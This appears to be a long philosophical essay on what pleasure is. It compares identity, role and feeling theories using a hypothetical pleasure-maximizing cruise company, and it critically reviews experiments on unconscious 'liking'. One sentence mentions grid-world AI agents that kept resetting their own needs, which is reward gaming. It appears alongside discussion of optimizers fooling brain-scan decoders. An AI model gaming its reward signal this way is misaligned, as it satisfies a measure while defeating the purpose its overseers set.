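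Her view is harder to reconcile with the evidence that some drugs cause pleasure without acting through the reward system, and that Berridge's rats still 'liked' sugar with almost no dopamine. If pleasure were dopamine release, it could not occur without dopamine release, so one clear case of pleasure without it would refute the view. The dopamine system also seems to drive the intense craving that people withdrawing from cocaine can feel without any euphoria. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that such cases led many scientists, including some former champions of the idea, to stop believing that dopamine activity is pleasure.

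Another difficulty arises on the account of the reward system that Pober uses. The system keeps track of how much reward it expects and how much it receives, and compares them:

learning signal = reward received − reward expected.

Suppose a customer expects a coffee worth 3 points and gets one worth 5. The signal is 2. After a few weeks the customer expects 5 points and the signal is zero, although the coffee is just as good. If dopamine carries this signal and dopamine release is pleasure, regular customers get no pleasure from excellent coffee. Berridge does not accept that the dopamine system computes these quantities, so the example counts against Morillo only if Berridge is wrong. But if Berridge is right, dopamine produces 'wanting', which is no better a candidate for N.

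### What follows if pleasure is N

Suppose that neuroscientists find the right N. A good dinner, a drug and an electrode can all produce N, and whichever does so produces pleasure, because pleasure is nothing more than N. So if N itself is the marker, it cannot occur without the experience of pleasure.

Identifying pleasure with the brain state N does not rule out pleasure without its proper object, because the identity puts no condition on what causes N or on whether the person has anything to be pleased about. Just as burning hydrogen makes real water, an electrode that produced N would produce real pleasure, even with no friend or peach to enjoy. A theorist could try to prevent this by including in N the brain activity that represents the friend, but an electrode could in principle produce that activity too while the friend was absent.

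An optimizer needs a correct measure of what makes one pleasure greater than another, as well as a way to identify which state is pleasure. In a simple gas, temperature corresponds to the average energy of the molecules' motion, not the total. A machine designed to raise the temperature, but which measured total energy instead, could meet its target by filling a larger tank with lukewarm gas. Similarly, if the intensity of pleasure depends on how fast certain neurons fire, a count of how many are firing could rise without the person enjoying things any more than before.

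In practice, nobody measures N directly. Functional MRI, the most common way of scanning brain activity, detects changes in blood oxygen that follow the activity of neurons by several seconds. A decoder, a program trained to estimate a person's state from such scans, then turns these changes into a score. Two steps therefore separate N from the score, and an optimizer can interfere with either. Caffeine reduces blood flow in the brain, so it can alter the scan without a matching change in the neurons. Someone who knows the decoder's weaknesses may be able to produce a scan that gets a high score for reasons unrelated to N. Even if the identity theory is true, the score can be wrong in these ways, just as a lit match can distort a thermometer's reading even though the theory of temperature is true. The first failure is still possible, but it now occurs between N and the instrument.

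A worse problem arises if scientists have chosen the wrong N. Suppose the cruise company must again choose between 100 points of pleasure from good food, music and companionship and 250 points, this time from stimulating N. It is only 80 per cent sure that it has found the right N, and stimulating the wrong one produces no pleasure. The expected result of stimulation is still 0.8 × 250 = 200 points, twice that of the alternative. The company would choose stimulation at any confidence above 40 per cent, even if it thought its theory was more likely false than true.

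If the theory is false, no passenger on any ship gets any pleasure from N, but the N meter will still show 250 points for each of them. The company could discover its mistake by noticing that the passengers look miserable and say they are. But if it treats the identity as settled, it can dismiss their complaints, since people do sometimes fail to notice their own pleasure. The smiles, reports and choices that led scientists to N are also the main evidence that could show they were wrong. Someone who pays for N therefore has a reason to keep collecting that evidence, even if it would be easy to fake.

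### Could N occur without pleasure?

Saul Kripke attacked the identity theory in lectures at Princeton in 1970, later published as *Naming and Necessity*. He argued against the claim that pain is the firing of C-fibres, slow nerve fibres that carry signals for dull or burning pain. Most C-fibres are outside the brain, so the claim is poor physiology, but Kripke's argument applies equally to any other physical state proposed as identical to pain.

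Kripke argued that if pain is the firing of C-fibres, it could not have been anything else. "Water" and "H2O" refer to the same substance even when people use them to describe how the world might have been, so no possible situation contains water without H2O. Likewise, if pain is C-fibre firing, there is no possible situation in which the fibres fire without pain or pain occurs without the fibres firing.

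But both situations seem possible. It also seems that water might have turned out not to be H2O, so an identity theorist can reply that such impressions are unreliable. According to Kripke, people who think they are imagining water without H2O are really imagining another liquid that looks and tastes like water. No similar explanation works for pain, because a state that feels exactly like pain is pain, and a state that does not feel like anything is not. Kripke concluded that the impression about pain is probably correct, and that pain is not the firing of C-fibres.

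Kripke's argument can also be made about pleasure. It seems possible for a brain to be in state N while its owner enjoys nothing, which would be a marker without experience. It also seems possible for someone to enjoy a novel without being in state N, in which case even a perfect N meter would miss the pleasure. Each of these possibilities matches a row in the table of failures.

However, these possibilities may not be ones that anyone can bring about. Some philosophers who agree with Kripke think that pleasure is distinct from N but that a law of nature ties the two together. An optimizer cannot break a law of nature, so on this view raising N would raise pleasure just as reliably as if they were identical. Someone who rejects Kripke's argument may still have the wrong N, so finding the right N matters much more to the cruise company than refuting Kripke.

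One reply from identity theorists is that pleasure may be less closely tied to how it seems than pain is. Carruthers thinks that conscious pleasure has a subtle feel that is easy to miss, and that some pleasure is not conscious at all. His example of unconscious pleasure is the signals the gut sends to deep parts of the brain when food contains sugar or fat. If he is right, someone whose brain is in state N but who feels nothing might have an unfelt pleasure. A pleasure could then lack its usual feel, much as water could have lacked its usual taste. But a defender of Kripke can restate the argument so that it concerns only felt pleasure, and this reply does not answer that version.

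Thomas Nagel suggested a more general reply in a footnote to *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?* (1974), and Christopher Hill developed it in the 1990s. People imagine neurons firing by picturing something they might see, but they imagine pleasure by putting themselves into a state a little like it. Because they can do one without the other, they can seem to imagine the neurons firing without pleasure even if the two are the same. Similarly, someone who knows a tune by ear but cannot read music might look at its score and imagine an orchestra playing those notes without playing the tune.

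David Chalmers objects that this only moves the problem, because a physical theory must also explain why people have such a special way of thinking about their own experience. If a complete physical description leaves that unexplained, the problem remains. If it does explain it, Chalmers doubts that this way of thinking can account for what people know about their pleasures. Identity theorists such as David Papineau answer part of this worry by denying that an identity needs an explanation, just as nobody needs to explain why Mark Twain was always in the same room as Samuel Clemens. David Lewis, whose version of the identity theory is closer to the role theory, replied to Kripke by denying that "pain" names the same state in every possible situation.

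Hill's reply weakens Kripke's argument by explaining why the claim that pleasure is N would seem false even if it were true, though it gives no reason to believe the claim. Kripke's argument is also weaker because nobody can imagine N in much detail. Most people who try will picture a diagram of a neuron, and their impression that it could exist without pleasure is not strong evidence about a working brain.

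### How much of the brain is N?

N might be the activity of a small site, such as a hedonic hotspot, or of a whole circuit that includes the site. Berridge argues that there is no true pleasure without activity in the hotspots. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an emerging picture in which the brain has no "pleasure centres". On this picture, neurons work in different modes and form different circuits as circumstances change, and some of these differences determine whether someone feels happy or sad.

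Neither stimulating a brain site to see whether pleasure increases nor damaging it to see whether pleasure disappears can show on its own whether activity there is N. Turning up a dimmer switch brightens the light in a room, and cutting the cable puts it out, but neither the switch nor the cable is the light. Similarly, a hotspot could be essential to pleasure but be only a part or a cause of N.

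The answer changes which interventions produce pleasure:

| Intervention | If N is activity in the small site | If N is activity in the whole circuit |
|---|---|---|
| A drug excites the site in a healthy brain | Pleasure | Pleasure, if the rest of the circuit responds |
| The drug excites the site, but damage has silenced the next structure | Pleasure | No pleasure |
| A technician excites neurons from the site in a dish | Pleasure | No pleasure |

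The case in the middle row resembles that of rats with a damaged ventral pallidum, which react to sugar as though it were bitter. If N were opioid activity in the nucleus accumbens alone, such a rat might be feeling pleasure while it gaped. That is hard to believe, which is a good reason to include more in N. But N can also include too much. If it includes the nerves to the face, a person with a paralysed face cannot enjoy food. If it includes most of the cortex, the definition rules out pleasure in decerebrate rats and infants born without a forebrain, although whether they feel it is a difficult question.

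A sensible rule is to include only what every pleasure has in common. The psychologist Paul Rozin suggested that very different pleasures, such as a good meal, a piece of music and a solved puzzle, "funnel together" into a common system in the brain. Sizer (2013), in *The Two Facets of Pleasure*, quotes this suggestion but thinks the word "pleasure" covers two systems. Activity in the dopamine system rises while an animal pursues something and falls just before it succeeds. A second, opioid-dependent system then takes over. Sizer counts both the excitement of the pursuit and the satisfaction at the end as facets of pleasure.

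If Sizer is right, Morillo found one of two Ns, and an optimizer that raises dopamine alone gives people a kind of pleasure. If Berridge is right, the same optimizer gives them 'wanting' and perhaps no pleasure. Some cocaine users crave the drug without feeling euphoria, which suggests that Berridge is closer to the truth when the dopamine system acts by itself, though in ordinary life excitement and enjoyment are usually mixed. A measure that added the two systems' activity would be a poor compromise, because an optimizer would raise whichever was easier to raise.

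The size of N also determines how much of a person an optimizer must keep. If N is small enough to occur in a dish of neurons, the cruise company can fill its ships with dishes instead of passengers. If N is a circuit that extends through much of the forebrain, the company will need something close to a whole brain for every point of pleasure it sells.

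## The view that pleasure is whatever plays a certain role

An octopus has a brain that has little in common with a human brain, and most of its neurons are in its arms. If pleasure is N, and an octopus cannot have N, then no octopus has ever felt pleasure. Role theorists reject this way of deciding whether octopuses feel pleasure, because they identify a state by its causes and effects.

### Putnam's octopus

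The classic argument is about pain, but it works equally well for pleasure. In *The Nature of Mental States* (1967), Hilary Putnam argues that an identity theorist must find one physical and chemical state that mammals, reptiles, octopuses and any aliens are in whenever they feel pain, and that no creature incapable of pain could be in. He thinks such a state is possible, since octopuses and mammals separately evolved eyes with nearly the same structure from different kinds of cells. But the theory requires similar convergence for every mental state. If hunger is one state in an octopus and a different one in a mammal, the claim that all mental states are brain states is false. Putnam refuses to take seriously the reply that "the octopus state or the mammal state" counts as a single state.

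Putnam suggests instead that pain is a matter of how the whole organism is organised. A table could describe this organisation by giving the probability of each next state and each movement for every combination of internal state and sensory input. For example, a table might give a hungry animal that tastes sugar a 90 per cent chance of entering state 2, and an animal in state 2 an 80 per cent chance of taking another bite. The table does not specify what state 2 is made of. It could be a state of neurons or of silicon, and Putnam notes that even a body with a soul could fit such a table.

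Putnam supports this view by observing that people judge whether an animal is hungry or thirsty by its behaviour. Similar behaviour is some evidence of similar organisation, but much weaker evidence of similar chemistry.

The argument about hungry octopuses does not affect someone who thinks that pleasure is a brain state but has no opinion about hunger. Brains that differ in detail may also match under a broader description. David Lewis, in *Reduction of Mind* (1994), imagines two calculators of the same design. When they add a column of figures, one stores the carried digit in register A and the other in register B, because a switch is set differently. Both carry digits in the same way, by using whichever register the switch selects. Octopuses and humans might similarly share a state that anatomists have not yet learned to describe. Even if they don't, a theory that covers only humans is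 enough for some purposes, such as those of a cruise company whose passengers are all human.

### A sample role

Philosophers have not agreed on a precise role for pleasure, but a reasonable first attempt would be that pleasure is the state that typically

- arises when a creature gets something it needs or values, such as food when it is hungry, a friend's company or the answer to a puzzle;
- holds the creature's attention on that thing;
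- makes the creature more likely to repeat whatever led to it;
- makes the creature choose to continue, unless it has something more important to do;
- leads a creature that can talk to judge, and sometimes say, that it is enjoying itself.

The psychologist Nico Frijda, whom Sizer quotes, calls some of the behaviour in the fourth line "acceptance wriggles". These are movements that intensify contact with something pleasant, such as rolling wine around the mouth. Frijda thinks people do something similar when they turn an interesting idea over in their minds.

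The list uses other mental words, such as "values" and "judge". If a role theorist then explained valuing in terms of pleasure, the definition would be circular. Lewis avoids this with a method from the mathematician Frank Ramsey. The theorist writes down how pleasure, desire and belief affect one another and behaviour, then replaces the three names with blanks. Whichever three states together fit the whole pattern are pleasure, desire and belief, so none has to be defined before the others.

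How much of the role must a state play to count as pleasure? If it must play all of it, babies and rats feel no pleasure, because they never report any. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that any role pleasure has may be fairly small and shared with simpler animals. But it is also easy to build something that plays a small role. If learning and choice were enough, Metoyer's grid-world agents, which kept resetting their own needs, would come uncomfortably close to having pleasure. Lewis accepts that there is no sharp line, and that a state can deserve its name even if it fits the role imperfectly. If two states both fit well enough, he is inclined to say that the name is ambiguous between them. Sizer thinks roughly this has happened with "pleasure".

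### The madman and the Martian

Lewis's "Mad Pain and Martian Pain" (1980) describes a man whose pain comes from moderate exercise on an empty stomach. The pain makes him think about mathematics, cross his legs and snap his fingers, and he doesn't want to be rid of it. A pleasure version might involve Tom, whose brain goes into state N whenever he walks past a red car, as other people's brains do during a good dinner. N makes him think about prime numbers and tap his left foot. He never looks for red cars, and he says no when asked whether he is enjoying himself.

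The other character in Lewis's paper is a Martian whose pain consists in the inflation of cavities in its feet (Alward, 2004, *Mad, Martian, but not Mad Martian Pain*). Suppose its pleasure is a different pattern of inflation. The Martian has no neurons, and therefore no N, but at dinner it gives the soup its full attention, asks for more, and books a table for the following week.

If pleasure is N, Tom feels pleasure and the Martian does not. A pure role theory, which considers only what a state does in the individual who has it, implies the opposite. Tom's N is then a marker without the experience of pleasure, and an N meter would detect it even with no errors of blood flow or decoding. The identity theory seemed to allow this first failure only when the instrument misread N, but on the pure role theory N itself can occur in the brain without pleasure.

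Lewis wanted to say that both the madman and the Martian feel pain. The compromise can be put in one sentence:

a creature feels pleasure if it is in the state that typically plays pleasure's role in creatures of its kind.

Tom feels pleasure because he is human and N typically plays that role in humans. The Martian does too, because the foot cavities play it in Martians. Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, defends the rule with the example of a pocket calculator, the Texas Instruments 58C. A certain state of its hardware means that register 17 contains the number 6099241494. If one calculator has a manufacturing fault, so that this state lacks its usual effects, the state still means the same thing, because that is what it means in 58Cs generally.

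Lewis therefore holds a kind of identity theory. Pleasure is whatever typically plays the role, so if neuroscience shows that N plays it in humans, pleasure in humans is N. A pure role theorist would say that pleasure is the more general property of having some state that plays the role. Tom lacks this property and the Martian has it. Lewis thinks the general property is too much of a jumble to cause anything, just as the property of "being either fried in Footscray or boiled in Bundoora" does not cause meat fried in Footscray to cook. He calls the disagreement over which property should be called pleasure superficial, and says he does not know whether he is a functionalist. Whether Tom feels anything is a substantive question, and the answer depends on whose causes and effects count.

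Taken literally, the compromise has the strange consequence that Tom's pleasure could end without any change in his brain. Suppose a disaster killed nearly everyone except Tom and a few others in whom N also only causes foot-tapping. N would then no longer be pleasure in humans, so Tom would no longer feel pleasure. Theorists can avoid this by counting the dead as members of the kind, but then Tom's pleasure depends on history instead. Lewis admits that it seems wrong for one person's feelings to depend on what happens in other people. He replies that the dependence is limited, since exceptions like Tom must be rare for the rule to work.

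An optimizer might make such cases common. If the cruise company bred a billion passengers in whom N fired constantly and had no effects, N would stop being the state that typically plays the role in humans. By Lewis's rule, N would then no longer be pleasure, though the company would still be paying for it.

### Tissue in a dish

Suppose a laboratory removes tissue from a human pleasure circuit, keeps it alive in a dish and makes it fire exactly as it would during a good dinner. Suppose also that the tissue includes all of N, although experiments on hotspots suggest that N may need more of the brain than that. An identity theorist has to say that there is pleasure in the dish. The pure role theory implies that there is none, because the firing does not hold anyone's attention or make anyone want to continue. Moreover, Putnam attributes pain to whole organisms, and a dish of cells has no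 preferences.

Lewis's answer depends on what kind of thing the dish is. He says that the state that is pain in humans can also occur in nonhumans, so the dish may contain the state that is pleasure in humans. But the dish feels pleasure only if that state plays the role in things of its own kind. If its kind is tissue cultures, it feels no pleasure. If it counts as a very badly injured human, it is in Tom's position. Lewis expected his rule to leave some cases unsettled, and this is probably one of them.

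Suppose the same activity occurs in a living patient after a surgeon has cut every fibre leading out of the circuit. The patient's mind wanders during dinner, and the meal doesn't affect what the patient orders next time. Pure role theorists still hold that there is no pleasure, while Lewis and the identity theorist hold that there is, since this patient is a human whose N has lost its usual effects.

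If the surgeon cuts only the nerves between the brain and the muscles, the pure role theorist's answer changes, because most of pleasure's role survives. The paralysed patient can still attend to the food, remember it and hope for more. Putnam considers two animals whose motor nerves have all been cut, so that neither can do anything. If only one still has working pain fibres, only that one can feel pain from an injury, because the capacity for pain depends on the animal's internal organisation.

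| Where the activity occurs | Pure role theory | Lewis | Identity theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| In a dish | No pleasure | Probably none | Pleasure |
| In a brain, with the circuit's outputs cut | No pleasure | Pleasure | Pleasure |
| In a brain, with the nerves to the muscles cut | Pleasure | Pleasure | Pleasure |
| In an intact brain | Pleasure | Pleasure | Pleasure |

An N meter would give the same reading in every row, so a company that accepted the pure role theory would have to check N's effects and keep enough of each passenger intact for N to produce them. The company could not fake the effects separately, with a device that lifted the cheeks and a recording that praised the soup, because the role requires a single state to produce all of them.

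### Whether the cause belongs to the role

The sample role begins with typical causes. Lewis also includes causes in *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications* (1972), where he defines a mental state partly by its connections to sensory stimuli. Putnam proposes a stricter version, in which an organism is in pain if and only if it receives certain inputs, normally from organs that detect damage.

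Under a similar rule for pleasure, an electrode deep in the brain would produce no pleasure, because it bypasses the senses. Bostrom's wired sponsor would insist that life had never been better, but would be mistaken. Every supposed case of pleasure without its proper object would instead be a case of pleasure markers without pleasure.

It is hard to believe that a state must have the right cause on every occasion to count as pain. A stroke can leave people with burning pain that originates in the brain, and it would be absurd to tell them they are not in pain because nothing is damaging their skin. The requirement is too strict for pleasure as well.

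The role theory still has to include causes, because craving also holds people's attention and keeps them doing things. One of the clearest differences is that pleasure typically comes from getting something, while craving typically comes from lacking it. The best version of the theory therefore says that pleasure is a state that good things *typically* cause. An episode caused by an electrode can then still be pleasure in the full sense, though without a proper object.

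This works as long as electrodes are unusual. If everyone wore one from birth, the typical cause of N would be an electric current. N would then fit the role less well, although it might still fit well enough to be called pleasure.

### A billion people with radios

If the role theory is true, a perfect imitation of pleasure's role would be pleasure. Ned Block argues in *Troubles with Functionalism* (1978) that this makes the theory too liberal, meaning that it attributes minds to things that have none. Block imagines giving each of a billion people in China a two-way radio and a few simple rules. Each person does the job of one small part of a brain, and together they control an artificial body for an hour. Suppose the body spends that hour eating cake. It concentrates on the cake, asks for a second slice and says it is enjoying itself. The network plays pleasure's role, but it is hard to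 believe that anything is enjoying the cake.

Putnam's proposal would already exclude this network, because it includes a condition under which no organism that feels pain can consist of parts that are themselves organised in the same way. He added the condition so that a swarm of bees would not count as a single sufferer. But it looks arbitrary. Block describes tiny intelligent creatures whose spaceships gradually replace the particles in a person's body and behave exactly as the particles did. That person would presumably still enjoy dinner, despite having other minds as parts.

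At the end of the 1980 paper and in the 1983 *Postscript to "Mad Pain and Martian Pain"*, Lewis answers the general charge that role theories leave out feeling. He argues that pain is a feeling, so a theory of what makes a state pain is already a theory of how that state feels. Asking whether a state is pain while ignoring how it feels would be like asking whether a number is composite while ignoring its factors. A critic may object that people who have never tried Vegemite cannot learn what it tastes like from any amount of information about causes and effects. Lewis replies that they lack an ability rather than information. Someone who has tasted Vegemite can recognise it, imagine it and predict whether they would welcome a second helping of Vegemite ice cream.

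This reply shows that the role theory is consistent, but it will not persuade anyone who starts from Block's example, because Block disputes that playing the role is enough for the network to feel pleasure. Lewis allows that even "the jangling of an enormous assemblage of beer cans" could play a mental state's role.

Our reaction to the network is not very strong evidence either. None of the billions of cells in a brain enjoys cake, and someone who had seen only the cells might doubt that the whole brain could. But people know from their own experience that brains can produce pleasure, and they have no such evidence about radio networks. Whether such systems can feel pleasure would matter a great deal if the cruise company replaced its passengers with cheaper software that attended, learned and chose as they did.

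## The view that pleasure is a feeling, and the case for unfelt 'liking'

On the feeling view, software that behaves like a delighted cruise passenger enjoys the cruise only if it feels good to be that software. Its material and behavior matter only if they affect how it feels.

The view that pleasure is a feeling is probably closest to what most people think before they read any philosophy. Bramble (2011), in *The distinctive feeling theory of pleasure*, argues that pleasantness is part of the experience itself, using the example of someone who smells jasmine while walking past a garden. The smell seems pleasant before the walker has had time to form an attitude towards it. A jammed finger similarly suggests that the unpleasantness of pain is part of the experience.

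### What sunbathing and cold beer have in common

If pleasure is a feeling, pleasures should be alike in how they feel. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick looked for a common quality in his own pleasures, from the coarsest to the most refined, and could find only that they all seemed desirable. Fred Feldman compares the warm, drowsy pleasure of lying on a beach with the cold, wet pleasure of a beer on a hot day, and thinks they feel nothing alike. Philosophers call this the heterogeneity objection. Smuts (2011), in *The feels good theory of pleasure*, considers it the main reason anyone would hold the otherwise odd view that an experience is pleasant because of how the person reacts to it.

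Roger Crisp replies that the objectors are looking for the wrong kind of likeness. Seeing red and seeing blue are both experiences of colour, even though there is nothing bluish about red. In the same way, enjoyable experiences differ from one another but all feel enjoyable. Shelly Kagan compares pleasantness to volume. A symphony, rain and birdsong are very different sounds, but we can rank them by loudness.

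Bramble rejects both comparisons, arguing that experiences of red and blue are alike because both are visual, whereas pleasures can come through any of the senses. Bramble adds that a tune can't be heard at zero volume, but someone who gets bored on a park bench can lose all the pleasure of sitting there and still experience sitting there. Pleasantness and volume do differ in this way, but this does little to weaken Kagan's point that very different things can vary along one dimension. Kagan could have used the strength of colour in a picture instead, since a picture without colour is still a picture.

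Smuts holds that all pleasures feel good, and offers metaphors such as a "warm glow" to describe the feeling further. People usually compare pleasures from memory, and Smuts points out that the remembered taste of a peach is a poor copy of the real one. It would be surprising if they could identify a quality that all pleasures share that way.

Bramble's own theory is that there is a single pleasant feeling, which usually comes in tiny amounts scattered through an experience. Somebody who enjoys Bach has these feelings throughout the music, unlike somebody who is bored by it. Each is too faint to notice by itself, and a sunbather and a beer drinker have them in different patterns, so neither can identify what their pleasures share. Similarly, a diner may never notice that bread and cheese both contain salt, though both would taste flat without it. Bramble suggests that an orgasm gives some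 idea of what a large dose of the feeling is like.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ivar Labukt suggests that the only mistake in feeling views may be the assumption that pleasure is one kind of experience, when it may be several. This suggestion fits Feldman's examples better than Bramble's theory does, but Labukt then has to explain what makes all these feelings pleasures.

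The replies show that Sidgwick's failure to find a common feeling is weak evidence against one, because people are often wrong about their own experience. But this also weakens the case for the feeling view. Bramble's pleasant feeling is nearly impossible to detect, so Sidgwick could have missed it, but there is also little direct evidence that it exists. If introspection is so unreliable, the impression that jasmine is pleasant in itself is weak evidence too.

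Two further objections concern what is special about this feeling. Aydede (2014), in *How to Unify Theories of Sensory Pleasure*, reports the objection that pleasantness has an opposite, which would be puzzling if it were a quality like the taste of strawberries. But warmth and cold are sensations too, and they seem opposed, so this objection may not be very strong. J. N. Findlay's objection is harder to answer. He argued that if pleasure were one more sensation, it would be an accident that everyone seeks it, just as it is an accident that people like sweet things. Bramble, following Irwin Goldstein, replies that people seek pleasure because they recognise that it is good. He thinks there is no explanation of why this feeling is good and the sound of Ella Fitzgerald's voice is not, and that none is needed.

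### Which failures the feeling view allows

On the feeling view, it doesn't matter where the feeling comes from. If an electrode makes someone feel exactly as they would at a friend's wedding, they have as much pleasure as they would there. So pleasure can always occur without its proper object and still be fully pleasure.

Any physical marker can fail in the other way, unless the marker state is always felt. It might always be felt because the feeling is that state, as Morillo thought, or because a law of nature ties the two together. Tom's brain goes into state N when he passes a red car. If N feels good to him, he has pleasure, even though he denies it. The same is true of the patient whose pleasure circuit a surgeon has cut off from the rest of the brain.

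Nobody can check such cases by asking, so it matters whether the brain's hedonic reactions are always felt. Berridge thinks some of them are unfelt.

### The masked faces and the drink

Psychologists since William James have mostly assumed that an emotion has to be conscious. Berridge and Winkielman (2003), in *What is an unconscious emotion*, argue that 'liking' can be unconscious. They think the nucleus accumbens and the structures connected to it produce a core reaction, and that conscious pleasure normally results when separate systems for awareness interact with it. When that interaction doesn't occur, the reaction can still influence what a person does without the person feeling anything.

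Winkielman and Berridge add in *Unconscious emotion* (2004) that the systems for basic reactions probably evolved before the systems for conscious awareness. But this supports their conclusion only if the first animals with such reactions felt nothing. Jaak Panksepp, by contrast, held that the oldest parts of the brain generate feelings by themselves.

Their main evidence comes from two experiments in *Unconscious Affective Reactions to Masked Happy Versus Angry Faces Influence Consumption Behavior* (Winkielman, Berridge and Wilbarger, 2005). In the first, 39 students rated their thirst and then classified faces on a screen as male or female. Each face had a neutral expression and stayed up for 400 milliseconds. Just before it, another face appeared for 16 milliseconds, too briefly for most people to notice. After eight trials with neutral hidden faces, the students did eight more in which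 the hidden faces were all happy, all neutral or all angry.

After each set, the students rated their mood and arousal and received a pitcher of lemon-lime Kool-Aid, some of them in the reverse order. They could pour and drink as much as they liked, and a hidden scale recorded the amounts. The faces made a clear difference only to thirsty students. These are the researchers' estimates for someone well above average in thirst:

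| | After angry faces | After neutral faces | After happy faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount poured | 37 ml | 58 ml | 79 ml |
| Amount drunk | 12 ml | 29 ml | 46 ml |
| Mood, from −5 to 5 | 2.3 | 2.0 | 1.7 |

The differences in mood are small enough to be chance, and they run the wrong way.

In the second experiment, 29 students took one sip of the drink and said what they would pay for a can. Those who answered straight after the hidden faces offered 37 cents if the faces were happy and 19 cents if they were angry. Thirsty students also wanted more of the drink after happy faces. A questionnaire with 20 mood words, such as "excited" and "irritable", again showed no effect on mood.

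Winkielman and colleagues conclude that the faces caused a positive or negative reaction that changed the students' behaviour but that the students could not detect in themselves. They concede that their measures might have missed a change in mood, but argue that a reaction strong enough to change how much people drink should be strong enough to report.

### How good the evidence is

The experiments may be about 'wanting' rather than 'liking'. The students' ratings of how delicious the drink was did not change in either experiment, though some accounts imply that happy faces made people like it better. The faces changed how much the students took, how much more they wanted and what they would pay, which are signs of 'wanting' by Berridge's own distinction. Winkielman and colleagues themselves explain the results by a change in the drink's "incentive value", its power to attract. Perhaps an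 unfelt 'liking' for the faces raised that value, but no measure in the experiments detects 'liking' separately.

A study of cocaine users raises the same difficulty. Anselme and Robinson (2015), in *"Wanting," "Liking," and Their Relation to Consciousness*, describe recovering addicts who could choose between injections of cocaine and salt water. At the lowest dose they chose cocaine more often, yet reported no more feeling from it than from salt water and believed they had tried both equally. Anselme and Robinson infer unconscious 'wanting', which is a more natural reading of the result than unconscious pleasure. They also concede that nobody has yet fully separated the unconscious processes from conscious wanting and liking in both directions.

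The timing in the second drink experiment is another weakness. The faces affected how much students offered for the drink only when they judged it before describing their mood. Students who described their mood first offered about 33 cents whichever faces they had seen, presumably because the effect had worn off. So the students whose offers were affected had not rated their mood immediately after seeing the faces.

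The samples were also small. As a rule of thumb, an experiment needs 16/*d*² people in each of two groups to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations. With 14 or 15 in each group, *d* is about 1, a large difference in mood. Detecting a slight lift in mood of 0.2 would take 400 people in each group. The researchers adjusted for how each student felt beforehand, which makes the comparison more sensitive, but probably not enough to exclude a slight lift. A slight lift might be enough to make someone pour an extra 42 millilitres of Kool-Aid, which is less than three tablespoons.

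It is also doubtful that the students were unaware of the expressions. The researchers tested their awareness by flashing a hidden face and asking which of two faces it had been. The students were right about 52 per cent of the time in the first experiment and 54 per cent in the second, close to guessing. But Shevrin, Panksepp and colleagues (2012) point out in *Subliminal Affect Valence Words Change Conscious Mood Potency but Not Valence* that both faces in each pair had the same expression and differed only in sex or ethnicity, so a student who had glimpsed a smile could not have used it to choose. In an earlier study by Sheila Murphy and Robert Zajonc, people choosing between different expressions did clearly better than chance, although the flashes were probably at least as hard to see. If the students did glimpse the smiles, there would be one less reason to think the whole process was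 unconscious, though this would not show that they felt anything.

Winkielman's laboratory has repeated part of the result. In *Influence of Suboptimally and Optimally Presented Affective Pictures and Words on Consumption-Related Behavior* (2018), Winkielman and Gogolushko tested 50 students with faces or words, flashed for 10 milliseconds or shown plainly for 200. Thirsty students again drank more after happy faces than after angry ones, but thirst made no difference to the faces' effect on pouring. Thirsty students drank less after pleasant words than after unpleasant ones, which the researchers had not predicted. Mood ratings did not change, though the researchers lost the answers to the longer mood questionnaire. They call the conclusion that faces leave mood unchanged "very tentative" and say it needs much larger samples.

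Other psychologists have had trouble replicating the research on which the drink experiments build. In 1993 Murphy and Zajonc reported that hidden smiles make people rate unfamiliar Chinese characters more favourably. Replication Index's *Unconscious Emotions* (2021), a critique on a psychology blog, notes that only 16 people were shown the hidden faces in the first of their studies, and that all four comparisons reported for that study only just reached statistical significance. Four results that all barely pass the threshold are unlikely without some selective reporting. The writer had tried and failed to get similar effects with pictures of beaches and dirty toilets, and had also found it impossible to hide a smile on a computer screen. A commenter on the post described at least five failed attempts to repeat the 1993 results. These failures don't refute the drink experiments, which measured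 something else, but they are a reason for an independent laboratory to repeat those experiments with several hundred people.

Shevrin and colleagues ran a stricter test. They flashed pleasant and unpleasant words so faintly that people could not tell whether a word had appeared. People felt more powerful when the words changed from unpleasant to pleasant and less powerful when they changed from pleasant to unpleasant, but how pleasant they felt did not change. Some of the team believed in unconscious emotion and others did not, and the result did not settle their disagreement. The words might have aroused an unconscious emotion that people noticed only as a sense of power, or they might have changed people's mood without any unconscious emotion.

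### Unfelt, or felt and not noticed

Suppose that larger experiments confirm the results, and that happy faces do cause 'liking' in people who report no change in how they feel. There are still three ways to understand what happens to them:

| Reading | Does it feel good? | Is it pleasure? | What an optimizer gets by raising 'liking' this way |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pleasure occurs | No | No | A marker without the experience |
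| Pleasure occurs unfelt | No | Yes | Pleasure that nobody feels |
| Pleasure is felt but not noticed | Yes | Yes | Good feelings that nobody reports |

A feeling theorist has to reject the middle reading, because an unfelt feeling is a contradiction. A role theorist could accept it if the reaction played enough of pleasure's role, and an identity theorist could if the reaction were N. No experiment can decide between the first two readings, because they differ only in what counts as pleasure, not in what people feel.

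The last reading depends on a distinction that Ned Block drew in 1995. A state is *phenomenally conscious* if there is something it is like to be in it. It is *access conscious* if the person can use it in reasoning, deciding what to do and reporting. The two usually occur together, but Block thinks one can occur without the other. Shevrin and colleagues use the example of a guest at a party who is deep in conversation when somebody nearby makes a remark. A moment later the guest's attention shifts, and they realise that they heard it. On Block's view, the guest may have experienced hearing the remark before having access to it. A sceptic can reply that the brain stored the sounds unconsciously and the experience began only when the guest's attention shifted.

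A mood questionnaire measures only the feelings people have access to, so the students' reports of no change in mood showed at most that they had no access to a good feeling. Berridge and Winkielman need the further claim that there was no such feeling.

To help decide whether 'liking' is felt or unfelt, researchers could train people to observe their moods, pay them for accuracy, or ask them to bet on whether the last set of faces was happy. If participants began to detect the effect, a faint feeling might have been there all along. But attention might also create a new feeling, and the effort of introspection might weaken an existing one.

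Researchers might also use brain scans to find a pattern of activity that accompanies reported pleasure, then look for it in people who drink more after hidden smiles but report nothing. Finding it would favour an unnoticed feeling, and finding activity only in deeper structures would favour an unfelt reaction. But they would have found the pattern by comparing people who report pleasure with people who don't, so it might reflect noticing pleasure, not feeling it. To tell which, they would need cases in which people feel something without noticing it, and those are the cases in dispute.

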